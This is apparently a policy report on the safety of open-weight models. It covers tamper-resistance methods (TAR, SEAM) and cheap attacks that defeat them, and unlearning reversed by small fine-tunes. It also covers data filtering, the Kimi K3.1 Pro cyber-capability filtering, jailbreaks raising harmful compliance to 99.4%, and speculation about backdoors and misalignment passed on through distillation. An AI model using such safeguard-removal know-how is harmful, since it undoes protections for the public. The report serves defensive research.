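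A model's answers are weaker evidence that it inherited a trait, because a host's filter can produce the same refusal as the weights. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared ten models and found that Chinese ones were more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional place. The gap appeared in open-weight models too, but the experiments could not separate the effect of the weights from that of the software serving them. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), ten of 19 models treated factual claims critical of China much like other political content, and providers caused some of the blocking in the other models.

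Models from outside China also refuse political prompts. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that both the Chinese model R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 refused such prompts even when they had negligible malicious intent. It also found that the country a prompt concerned did not affect refusals, which conflicts with *What a Model Refuses*. The newer result is more convincing on the effect of country because it compares requests that are otherwise identical.

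Distillation may pass misalignment, as well as political censorship, from teacher to student. As evidence that misalignment can spread this way, Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues. Cloud and colleagues attribute the transfer of such traits to hidden signals in the teacher's output, so removing visibly bad answers from the training data may not prevent it. The finding is a reason to test distilled models, but it does not show that any widely used derivative has become misaligned in this way.

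Inherited backdoors are still only a suspicion. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when a model receives a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Meinhardt and colleagues write that there is "no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors" in advanced AI systems, though they expect past cases involving Chinese technology, such as Hikvision equipment, to prolong the speculation. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because an ordinary safety test is unlikely to include the trigger. An exact copy of a model with a backdoor would also contain it, and a fine-tuned derivative might. Running the model on one's own servers would not remove the backdoor from its weights.

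## Safeguards meant to survive modification

Repairing a fine-tuned model only helps if the deployer wants it to be safe. To protect against modifiers who don't, the original developer must build in safeguards before release that modifiers can't easily undo. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safety property survives deliberate changes to the weights. If developers could achieve it easily, premise 2 would be wrong about the safeguards inside a model, and hostile or careless modifiers would matter much less.

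A developer can try to make a model's refusals persist after modification, or it can leave dangerous capabilities out of the model so that a modifier would have to teach them. Teaching a capability requires suitable material and more training than bringing out knowledge the model already has.

### TAR: training against simulated tampering

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe two prominent attempts at persistent refusals, called TAR and SEAM. In both, the developer gives a finished model extra training that reduces a combined loss:

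L = L_def + λ L_ret

L_def is high when the model is poorly protected, and L_ret is high when the model has lost behaviour the developer wants to keep. The number λ is the weight the developer gives to L_ret.

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, comes from a 2025 paper by Tamirisa and colleagues. The developer repeatedly attacks its own model. In each round it simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, checks how far the damaged model still prefers to refuse, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. With θ standing for the original weights, the protective part of the loss is

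L_TAR(θ) = average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))

Here attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attack. The developer has a sample refusal and a sample harmful answer for each harmful request, and L_TR falls as the damaged model comes to favour the refusal. In simplified form,

L_TR = −log σ(m)

where m is the strength of the model's preference for refusing, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Consider two imaginary versions of a model:

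| | m before attack | Loss before attack | m after attack | Loss after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 5 | 0.01 | −3 | 3.05 |
| Version B | 3 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.31 |

Ordinary safety training would favour the version of a model that refuses more firmly on the day of release, whereas TAR favours the version that still tends to refuse after the attack.

The developer must also stop this training from ruining the model for everyone else. In TAR, L_ret has two parts:

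L_ret = CE(harmless text) + ‖h_θ − h_θ₀‖²

Cross-entropy (CE) measures how badly the model predicts the text. The other term measures how far the model's internal activity on that text (h_θ) has moved from its activity before TAR training (h_θ₀).

Because L_TAR is an average, a version that withstands most of the simulated attacks but fails against one can still score well. The formula also doesn't measure resistance to attacks that the developer did not simulate. A developer can add more kinds of attack, but each adds to the computation needed for training. Kuo and colleagues ran TAR for 750 rounds with 4 to 16 simulated steps in each, which required 3,000 to 12,000 steps of harmful fine-tuning to protect one small model.

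### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

SEAM (Wang et al., 2025) lets a modifier train the model on harmful answers, but the training also damages the model's general ability. A fraud ring that removed the refusals this way would have a model too weak to be useful.

The method works on gradients. Let g_harm be the gradient of the model's loss on harmful answers, and g_ok the gradient of its loss on harmless ones. SEAM's self-destructive loss is the cosine of the angle between them:

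L_SD = cos(g_harm, g_ok)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. A modifier who trains on harmful answers moves the weights a small distance against g_harm. If the step size is η, the loss on harmless answers changes by about

−η ‖g_harm‖ ‖g_ok‖ cos(g_harm, g_ok)

If both gradients have length 2 and the step size is 0.1, a single step has these effects:

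| Cosine | Change in loss on harmful answers | Change in loss on harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| −1 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

The modifier makes the same progress on harmful answers in every row. When the cosine is negative, each step also makes the model worse at harmless tasks, so the developer trains the model to lower the cosine.

SEAM's full L_def adds a term, −log CE(harmful answers), which falls as the model assigns harmful answers lower probability. The logarithm keeps this term from dominating, since doubling the cross-entropy (CE) lowers the term by 0.69 whether CE starts at 1 or at 10. Wang and colleagues used only the model's loss on sample refusals for L_ret, with no harmless text, because they found that this kept the model's internal response to harmful prompts more stable.

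The calculation holds only for a small step from the released weights. The gradients change as the modifier moves away from that point, and the formula does not guarantee that they stay opposed.

### What persistent refusals cost, and how well they hold

In Kuo and colleagues' tests on Alpaca, both methods generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions. They measured how closely the models' answers matched reference answers and how often the models refused harmless requests. They chose the number of simulated steps in TAR to balance these needless refusals against compliance with harmful requests. A developer can lower λ to get more protection, but doing so makes the model less useful.

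Such losses matter more for a company with a diffusion-first strategy than for most. It wins users by offering a model they can adapt to almost anything, and a defence against fine-tuning may also interfere with lawful fine-tuning. For instance, a toxicology laboratory might have training data that looks much like SEAM's harmful examples, and could damage its own copy of the model by training on that data. Both methods prepare the model for harmful training, so neither is aimed at the accidental safety loss that harmless data can cause.

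The protection is also much weaker than the formulas suggest. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues reported that cheap attacks raised the success rate of harmful requests against models with these safeguards to between 16% and 96%, from below 10% in nearly every case. They attribute the weakness to harmful knowledge from pretraining, which the safeguards leave in the weights. They devised an extra training stage that developers can add to either method, but it reduced the attacks' success by only 10% to 20%. Their experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the exact rates may not apply to a model the size of Kimi K3. However, there is no obvious reason a larger model, which contains more knowledge, would be easier to protect this way.

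Even if TAR worked perfectly, it would protect only the model file it was applied to. Meta has published both the pretrained and the safety-trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B. If Meta protected only the safety-trained version, someone who found it hard to modify could start from the pretrained one. A developer that relied on refusals surviving modification would have to withhold every unprotected version, including the pretrained models that researchers and small companies often prefer to build on.

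Some researchers have tried to remove the knowledge itself from a finished model, which they call unlearning. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. So few examples could hardly teach a model a scientific field from scratch, which suggests that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. Bengio and colleagues also report that people who know how to fine-tune can often undo attempts to suppress a concept, such as violence, in a model's internal workings.

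### Filtering the pretraining data

If hidden knowledge comes back so easily, developers may do better to keep the model from learning it at all by filtering the data before or during pretraining. A keyword search takes little compute and can flag suspicious documents, and a small model trained for the purpose can then decide which to discard.

The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dual-use biology out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. Filtering added less than 1% to training compute, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The models substantially resisted this throughout, and outperformed models with safeguards added after pretraining by more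 than a factor of ten.

By comparison, six updates on 100 examples were enough to undo Llama 2's refusals. But the main obstacle to undoing filtering is getting a large collection of relevant text and the expertise to choose it, rather than computing power. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. One of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that in around nine hours, for less than $20 at the $2 an hour that Hyperstack charged for each chip when it served Kimi K3. Filtering should therefore stop a casual modifier far better than it stops a state laboratory, which may have both the text and the expertise.

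Later work supports the basic result in another field. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For the same loss of medical ability, removing individual tokens damaged other abilities less than removing whole documents did. Filtering also became more effective as models grew. The largest filtered models did only about as well on medical text as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. This is encouraging because many defences work only on small models, though even the largest models in the study were far smaller than K3.

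O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use a dangerous passage if it was in the prompt, and more careful filtering would not change that. This limitation mattered less when people mostly used models as chatbots and had to find the passage themselves. A model that searches the web can find, read and apply the passage, and the person may never need to understand it.

The filter also has to catch nearly everything it targets. Bengio and colleagues point out that this is difficult to ensure in datasets as large as those used to train leading models, and that nobody fully understands which features of the data produce which abilities. Casper and colleagues judged OpenAI's biology filter for gpt-oss ineffective. A developer that discovers after pretraining that its filter failed can only release the model anyway, withhold it, or pay to train another.

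How much a developer loses by leaving knowledge out of a model also depends on the subject. Leaving out how to enhance a pathogen loses little, because few customers need a general assistant that understands it. Far more customers want a model that writes good code, and that skill is much of what a model needs to attack other people's software.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI ran into this problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026, around the time China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 post-trained using much more computing power for reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training increased. It traced the improvement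 to security-related text in the mid-training data, used between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then measured the difference with an in-house test that uses recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the usual protections against attack switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to gain enough control of the program to run code of its choice.

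| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Maier, Constantin and a Reuters story, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), give the same scores for the two versions of K3.1 Pro. Outsiders can now repeat the test on the released model, but they would need the unreleased version to check how much effect the filtering had.

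Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the unfiltered version had gained 57.2 percentage points on K3, and filtering reversed only 9.5 of them, about a sixth. Most of the improvement apparently came from training with no obvious connection to security. This would make sense if exploiting a flaw mostly requires the skills of a good programmer: reading code closely, forming a theory about it and testing the theory many times.

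The filtering was probably also weaker because it started late. O'Brien and colleagues kept the unwanted text away from their models from the beginning, whereas Moonshot started with K3, which had already finished pretraining. K3.1 Pro therefore tests only how much a developer can achieve by leaving security material out of the later stages of training, and is a poor test of whether pretraining filters work for hacking.

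Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it wrote that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the filtering also moved the model from above DeepSeek's open rival to below it. But this standard permits more capability as closed models improve. If every developer of open models stayed just behind the best closed ones, each would meet the standard, and the hacking ability of downloadable models would keep growing nearly as fast as that of closed models. Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders inspect their own software, including old systems that seldom get a security review. Attackers and defenders rely on the same skill, which gives developers another reason not to filter too hard.

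### Could retraining restore the missing skill?

Fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on security tasks would very likely bring its score back to 90.5%, though there seems to be no published test of this. Moonshot produced the higher score by training the same base model on more relevant data, so the base model can learn the skill. The released version already solves four tasks in five, and extending an ability the model has is easier than introducing one it lacks. Reports of software flaws are also far easier to find than detailed text about biological weapons, because security researchers publish them so that others can fix their systems.

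The main counterargument is cost, because reinforcement learning on a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters requires a great deal of hardware, plus software environments for the model to practise in. A small criminal group would struggle to pay for that, though a state or a well-funded company would not. The group would also have little reason to try, since most attackers will use the model as it is when filtering lowers a score only from 90.5% to 81%. A filter that removed more of the skill would give attackers a stronger motive to retrain the model, so K3.1 Pro is weak evidence of how durable a thorough filter would be.

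Moonshot had published the weights by early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model's refusals offer little further protection. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a 9 November report for FAR.AI, found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once the researchers had bypassed its safeguards. The 81% figure is therefore the better guide to what K3.1 Pro could do for an attacker.

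### Testing for the worst case before release

A developer that cannot prevent tampering can still find out what it would produce before deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss, by Wallace and colleagues, is the clearest example. The researchers assumed that somebody would remove the model's refusals and then try to make it as dangerous as possible. They used what they called malicious fine-tuning, training a biology version on tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and a cyber version on hacking challenges of the kind used in security competitions.

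OpenAI compared the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and with the open models that people could already download. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its "High" level of capability in both biology and cybersecurity. Compared with the other open models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what was available in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI wrote that these findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

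The comparison with o3 makes OpenAI's test more demanding than Moonshot's. OpenAI compared a deliberately worsened model with a threshold it had set in advance, while Moonshot compared two versions of its own model, neither of which an attacker had modified, and aimed to stay behind its competitors. Moonshot's experiment does show how much difference the data filtering made, which OpenAI's does not. A developer could run both tests by filtering the data, measuring the effect and then training the filtered model on the missing subject to see how quickly the skill returns.

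In August 2025, OpenAI published a test in which it tried to remove the safeguards from its open model gpt-oss before release. The modified model refused almost nothing. Casper and colleagues knew of no other test of this kind. In July 2026, a counter-terrorism specialist urged developers to run and publish such tests, and knew of no major release that had done so. This overlooked OpenAI's test, but a narrower version of the complaint may be right. OpenAI removed the refusals by further training, while the specialist was chiefly concerned with methods that edit the weights directly. gpt-oss was also much smaller than the open models that appeared in 2026.

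Expense explains only part of this. Simulating an expert attacker is costly, but any company that can afford to train a model can afford to test whether an amateur could remove its refusals. The company may be more reluctant to publish the result, since the test would almost certainly show that an amateur could.

Worst-case tests also go out of date. OpenAI's researchers used the training methods and software tools of 2025, and people who download gpt-oss today can combine it with better ones. The developer can't recall the weights after release, so it has to allow for future improvements beforehand by leaving a margin between the test results and the level it considers unacceptable. The size of that margin is largely guesswork, because it depends on techniques that nobody has invented yet.

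Outside testers could check a developer's judgement, but only if they get the weights before the public release. Moonshot left about twelve days between launching K3.1 Pro on its own service and the deadline for publishing the weights. In that time outsiders could prompt the model, but they could not fine-tune it as an attacker would unless Moonshot gave them the weights. FAR.AI's findings about K3.1 Pro appeared after the weights were public, too late to affect the release.

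## Developers and deployers in lower-income countries

When modifying a model removes the original developer's safeguards, users depend on whoever builds the product to replace them. Premise 4 of the argument is that these deployers often fail to do so. Such failures matter a great deal in lower-income countries, where cheap, adaptable models are especially attractive and one small organisation may modify a model, host it and offer it to the public.

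### What they build

Human Progress' *China's AI Is Surging Across Africa* quotes an August 2026 New York Times article reporting that thousands of African developers had turned to Chinese models in the past year. Entrepreneurs in Kenya use them for legal and business services. Developers in Nigeria have made teaching tools for high-school students, and others in Ghana are building local chatbots.

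Many of these developers use more than one supplier. The Nigerian insurance platform Curacel uses Zhipu's GLM to write code, extract and classify data, and handle some customer-service requests, according to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026). Curacel keeps Western models for more complex or sensitive work. African developers also use American open models. Crane AI Labs fine-tuned Google's Gemma to make a small Swahili model, and health workers and farmers were among the people who tried the company's app, according to Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*. The health start-up Cliniva built its service partly on MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models, according to ImpactAlpha's *From apps to infrastructure, African startups are building AI for Africa*.

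The Indian government has long preferred open-source software for public systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a survey by India's competition authority in which 76% of start-ups built their applications on open-source technology, a broader category than open-weight models. The government's translation platform, BHASHINI, combines open and proprietary models.

In Southeast Asia, developers in richer neighbouring countries do some of the adaptation. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes Sailor, a family of models that a laboratory and a university in Singapore developed from Alibaba's Qwen for Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Malay and Lao. A developer in Laos who uses Sailor therefore relies on decisions about its behaviour made first by Alibaba and then in Singapore.

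The best-documented cases come from East Africa, particularly Uganda and Kenya. Developers in Latin America may have different needs, because far more digital text exists in Spanish and Portuguese than in Luganda or Acholi.

### Why open models appeal to them

*Closing the Adoption Gap*, a July 2026 report by Kapur and Rosenberg for the American think tank New America, examines how developers in poorer countries choose and use AI, drawing on interviews, surveys and case studies from the Global South. It concludes that adoption depends less on a model's capability than on how well the model fits existing work and institutions. It also finds that scarcity has encouraged some useful habits, such as running models on local devices and collecting data with the people who will use the product.

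*China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), a November analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment, draws on press reports, policy documents and Hugging Face data. Munga argues that African developers are "choosing what China offers" rather than choosing China, and that they might switch if American companies offered competitive products. Both studies are about adoption, so they are more useful for understanding why a team picks a model than what the team does about safety afterwards.

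Price is the most obvious attraction. A Kenyan entrepreneur used about a million legal documents to adapt a Chinese open model into a search tool, which cost about $25,000 to develop and maintain. *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* (张, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper's account of New York Times reporting, gives the entrepreneur's estimate that using a commercial American model such as Claude could have cost more than $1 million, 40 times as much. This is one customer's estimate for one product, and the saving is much larger than the South Korean benchmark comparison suggests.

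Hardware also limits the choice of model. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity supplies and connectivity among the obstacles to adoption, and recommends that developing economies adapt affordable, task-specific models. Open weights make this possible because anyone can compress them. For example, Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, offers a 7.9 GB version of one of its models, which runs on a chip that Google lets people use for free.

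Holding the weights themselves also lets banks and financial start-ups keep identity documents and customer files on their own servers, and they do not have to worry that a foreign supplier will close their account. Lim and Wen describe the competition between China and the United States as partly a contest for leverage over the countries that come to depend on their AI. African developers quoted in the Chinese accounts compare using a closed American model to renting a house, and using an open Chinese one to owning it.

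The comparison is only partly right, because the owner still needs somewhere to run the model. As allAfrica points out, the owner depends instead on whoever supplies the chips and cloud services. Kenya's government gets computing services from a data centre in Konza that Huawei built with a Chinese loan. Running an American open model there would not end Kenya's dependence on Chinese technology.

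Local control has a cost for safety as well, since the bank has to watch for dangerous advice and withdraw a faulty model itself.

### How Sunbird adapted Qwen

Sunflower shows what this responsibility involves. Sunbird developed it from Alibaba's Qwen 3 and launched it in October 2025 in versions with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance described it as "built by Ugandans, for Ugandans" in *Uganda launches an Artificial Intelligence (AI) language model*. The description is true of the adaptation, but Alibaba did most of the original training, as Sunbird's paper makes clear.

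Ugandans speak about 40 languages, most of which have little text online. Akera and colleagues scanned out-of-print books and school textbooks, transcribed more than 500 hours of Simba FM radio talk shows, and collected dictionaries, proverbs and folklore. They also used Bible translations in 28 languages, some in archaic wording. Where a language had too little text, they used another model to translate English sentences into it. The collection had about 750 million characters.

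Training had three stages. In the first, continued pretraining, Qwen learned to predict the new text just as it had learned to predict its original data. For the larger model, this took about eight hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips, or 64 chip-hours. At $4 per chip-hour, twice what Hyperstack charged for an older H100, that would cost $256. Finding and preparing the text must have cost far more.

The team then trained a low-rank adapter on 2,347 translation examples and 726 general ones to teach the model to follow instructions. In the last stage, they trained the model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Some pairs taught it facts, such as that the king of Buganda has the title Kabaka, and others taught it not to keep repeating the same word.

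This training greatly improved the model's command of Ugandan languages. The 32-billion-parameter model's average chrF score across 31 languages rose from 0.192 to 0.400. chrF rates a translation from 0 to 1 by how many short strings of letters it shares with a human translation. Akera and colleagues also used AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, in the three African languages that both the test and Sunflower cover. The figures are percentages, and guessing would score about 25%.

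| Model | Luganda | Kinyarwanda | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before adaptation | 25.2 | 26.0 | 33.4 | 28.2 |
| Sunflower-32B | 37.0 | 38.6 | 49.4 | 41.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, not adapted | 31.6 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 38.0 |
| GPT-4o, a closed model | 52.8 | 64.2 | 77.4 | 64.8 |

Before adaptation, Qwen was barely better than guessing in Luganda. Sunflower improved on it in all three languages but remained far behind GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024. A model that translates well may therefore still give poor advice.

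These results also complicate the usual explanation for why Sunbird chose Qwen. allAfrica reports that Sunbird's developers tried models from Meta and Google and found that Qwen understood Ugandan languages better. But on AfriMMLU the unmodified Qwen model scored lower than a much smaller Gemma, and the two companies' models each led on one of the main translation scores. Qwen's advantage may have been that it learned the languages more easily, which these comparisons of unmodified models do not measure.

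The training recipe doesn't establish whether the finished Qwen-based model still refuses harmful requests, so someone would have to test it. Continued pretraining appears to have changed all of the model's weights, and full fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can destroy refusals. The later stages concentrated on translation, facts and fluency. But Akera and colleagues mixed conversations into the new text so that the model would not forget how to follow instructions, and this may also have preserved some of its safety training.

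### Between the model and the farmer

Sunbird is both Sunflower's modifier and one of its hosts, since it sells or gives other organisations access through its programming interface. Others can host the model too. Featherless' *Sunflower-14B* (2025) lists the smaller model on a commercial service, in a compressed format. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-32B* mentions seven compressed copies of the larger one, made for programs that run on personal computers. Users must log in to Hugging Face and accept Sunbird's conditions to download the original, so Sunbird has some idea of who they are, but not of what they do with the model.

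Farmers get weather forecasts and crop advice from Sunflower in more than 30 languages. 国际在线's *非洲的开发者们更愿意使用中国AI模型* (2026) describes a Ugandan coffee grower who uses it to communicate about crop conditions and farm management. In northern Uganda, Sunbird has also worked with Amara Hub, a non-profit that serves communities with few agricultural advisers and poor internet connections. Farmers there speak in their own languages to a system that uses Sunbird's speech and translation services, according to Sunbird AI's *Artificial Intelligence With Social Impact*.

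A mistake could enter this service at several points. The speech system might transcribe a farmer's words incorrectly, the translation model might get a word wrong, or the source of the advice might be mistaken. Amara Hub is closest to the farmers and best placed to hear complaints, but it cannot retrain the translation model, so it would need to pass the complaints on to Sunbird, which can.

The farmer can catch only some of these errors. In its documentation for a newer model, *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B*, Sunbird AI warns of "fluent, confident and wrong output" and advises users to have a speaker check answers in languages the model handles less well. A native Luganda speaker will notice a garbled sentence but may not notice that a well-formed one recommends the wrong planting date.

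### Why Sunbird also uses Gemma

Sunbird has since built models on Google's Gemma. Munga's explanation is that small Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run, fit on phones, and can learn speech as well as text, which is useful where many people cannot read. According to allAfrica, the developers turned to Google for another project because Sunflower had given answers about China's political system that favoured Beijing and had avoided some sensitive questions. Both reasons could have played a part.

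Translation quality alone would have given Sunbird AI little reason to use Gemma. Sunbird scored two of its 2026 models on the same chrF test, averaging translations into and out of English. One is based on Qwen 3.5 and has 9 billion parameters. The other, described in *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B*, is a smaller model based on Gemma that accepts speech.

| Language | Built on Qwen 3.5 | Built on Gemma 4 |
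|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Luganda | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Acholi | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Ateso | 0.38 | 0.23 |

The Gemma model is clearly worse at translation, but it can transcribe speech, with a word error rate of about 16% in Swahili and 50% in Luganda. Sunbird released both models as previews and asked people not to build finished products on them yet.

Sunbird has therefore chosen between Alibaba and Google task by task, as Curacel does in Nigeria, rather than switching entirely to Google. A senior official in Kenya's digital ministry has likewise said that African countries want to use the strengths of both Chinese and American technology. This willingness to switch makes it harder for a company or government to gain lasting influence from a popular open model. It also requires more safety testing, because results for a Qwen derivative do not apply to its Gemma replacement, which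 may refuse different requests and show different political biases.

Sunbird AI's *Sunbird Tutor (Gemma 4 E2B)* describes an Android app that uses a Gemma model to answer spoken science questions in Ugandan primary schools without an internet connection. It warns against using the model for medical, legal or financial advice, and states that nobody has formally measured how well the model works in a noisy classroom. The warning about medical advice is sensible but hard to apply, because malaria prevention is one of the app's six topics and a pupil might easily go on to ask about a sick relative.

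Because the app works offline, it is available in schools that a closed model could not reach. For the same reason, Sunbird cannot watch for bad answers, and a correction reaches a phone only when somebody updates the app.

The choice of starting model also affects safety. Google adds "IT" to the names of Gemma versions that it has trained to follow instructions. Sunbird lists an IT version as the starting point for its general Gemma model, but the plain version as the starting point for the tutor. The description of its Qwen 3.5 model lists Qwen3.5-9B, while the model's Hugging Face record lists Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the version from before post-training. The plain Gemma and Qwen "Base" labels may be loose. If they are accurate, the tutor and the Qwen model started without most of the original developers' safety training, and what they refuse depends largely on what Sunbird taught them.

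### What Sunbird tested

Sunbird retests its models after fine-tuning. Professional translators helped it write a test for 31 languages, covering 20 situations such as banking, obstetrics, farming and emergencies. The test measures only how well a model translates, and a model that translates a midwife's instructions perfectly can still give poor advice of its own.

Akera and colleagues give one example of such advice, a reply to someone who asked in Rutooro what to do for a child with a fever. The reply began with a statement that malaria is a serious disease, followed by advice to give plenty of water. The published version is shortened, so it is unclear whether the full reply also included advice to get a malaria test or go to a clinic. Either way, testing whether the model refuses requests would miss the problem, because a parent who asks this question needs an accurate answer.

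Volunteers also tested the models, in person and through an online campaign that invited people to "break the system". Akera and colleagues write that this testing covered safety and bias as well as ability, and that they made new training examples to correct the problems people reported. The testing gave speakers of many languages a way to complain, and their complaints changed the model. But the paper's main text gives no safety figures or refusal test results. The limitations it lists concern slang, invented facts, single-word translations and replies in the wrong language.

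The documentation for the later models also gives detailed translation scores and frank warnings but no safety results. Sunbird used reinforcement learning to reward the Qwen 3.5 model for good translation, factual accuracy, answering in the right language and following instructions, but lists no reward for refusing harmful requests. For Sunflower-32B, Sunbird reports that it filtered harmful content out of the training data. It does not describe filtering users' inputs or the model's answers, or monitoring use, though it may do some of this without publishing it.

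A before-and-after refusal test would be harder to interpret in Luganda than in English. The original Qwen model understood so little Luganda that it might have answered many harmful requests with nonsense, which is harmless but not a refusal. The following figures are invented to show the problem.

| Reply to 100 harmful requests | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 30 | 60 |
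| Nonsense | 60 | 10 |
| Harmful answer | 10 | 30 |

Harmful answers have tripled here, but the share of refusals among replies that make sense has fallen only from 75% to 67%. Most of the increase comes from the model's better Luganda, so training it to refuse as often as before would remove little of the extra harm. A tester who did not count nonsense replies separately could easily blame the wrong cause.

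Testing in English would show whether the model still refuses harmful requests in that language, but not whether it recognises a request for a dangerous remedy in Acholi. An AI judge is also unlikely to be reliable in a language that most models handle poorly.

### Limited means and local knowledge

Small teams in poor countries have fewer resources for making their models safe, though not necessarily too few. The Social Science Research Council cites an estimate that Africa has 1% of the world's AI talent, and Sunbird's paper credits funding from the American Hewlett Foundation and a Canadian development agency. Rethink Priorities' *Enabling AI for Good* lists 60 possible barriers to socially useful AI projects in low- and middle-income countries, based on 13 expert interviews and a literature scan. A team that must overcome several of these barriers before launching may well put off testing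 for unlikely misuse.

People's time is probably a bigger obstacle than computing power, though. Sunbird trained its largest model in less than a day, and models in laboratory experiments have gone back to refusing harmful requests after training on as few as ten safety examples. But Sunbird's translation test required 100 sentences in each of 31 languages, or 3,100 translations. A test with 100 harmful requests in each language would need another 3,100, and speakers of all 31 languages would then have to read and judge the answers. A funder could pay for this work once and let every team working in those languages reuse it.

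Local teams also have the advantage of knowing the language, which money cannot easily buy. Akera and colleagues argue that people who speak a language can find a model's failures faster and understand them better than a distant company that hires contractors. For instance, they noticed that when people wrote in Dopadhola, the model sometimes replied in Acholi, a related language with more training data. A tester who knew neither language could have counted the reply as a success.

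Some harms depend on local conditions as well as language. Cliniva's Yulia Sidorova says that African patients are "completely invisible to foreign models" and that a pregnancy in rural Kenya is clinically different from one in London. A model trained mainly on advice for Londoners may recommend a clinic or a drug that a Kenyan patient cannot get. With open weights, a local team can correct this without waiting for the original developer. Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* argues that access also helps safety research by letting outside evaluators examine models and fine-tune them to be safer.

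Original developers have done some work on African languages. Google Translate supports more than 240 languages, and Meta's translation project covers over 50 African ones, according to The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* (2026). Google also worked with African universities on WAXAL, a public collection of recorded speech, which Sunbird used to train its classroom tutor. But Sunbird can probably learn from a Ugandan farmer's complaint faster than either company.

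Local control does not guarantee that a model serves local people well. In late 2025, the China Media Project asked Sunflower questions in Luganda, three times each. The answers on Taiwan's history were balanced, but others matched Chinese government positions, describing China as a kind of democracy and avoiding criticism of its human-rights record. Those traits could well have come from Qwen.

Members of Uganda's parliament can set their own salaries, and their pay has caused public anger. When asked about it, Alibaba's Qwen models acknowledged the controversy. Sunflower, Sunbird's adaptation of Qwen, was more favourable to the politicians and explained the high salaries as a reward for hard work and a way to attract talent. Sunbird has partnered with the Ugandan government since 2023, and the China Media Project warns that governments could use such models to shape what their citizens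 read.

The test does not show that anyone intended this. The new training text may have contained more praise than criticism of politicians, or the model may have written a bland answer in a language it handled less well. Three replies to each question are also too few to measure how often this happens. Still, local adaptation apparently changed the model's political answers as well as its vocabulary, and testing translation alone would not have revealed the change.

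### Practice in richer countries

Much of what Sunbird's published testing lacks is also missing in richer countries. The American host in Agarwal's audit ran Kimi K3 without a filter, Moonshot's checks on hosts do not cover refusals, and developers rarely publish tests against hostile fine-tuning.

Less is known about ordinary deployers, because there seems to be no published survey of how many of them, in rich or poor countries, retest refusals, add filters, monitor use or collect reports of harm. Premise 4 is plausible, since several well-documented products come without evidence of these steps. But the "often" in that premise is based on individual cases, and those cases give no reason to think that teams in Kampala are more careless than teams in Seoul or San Francisco.

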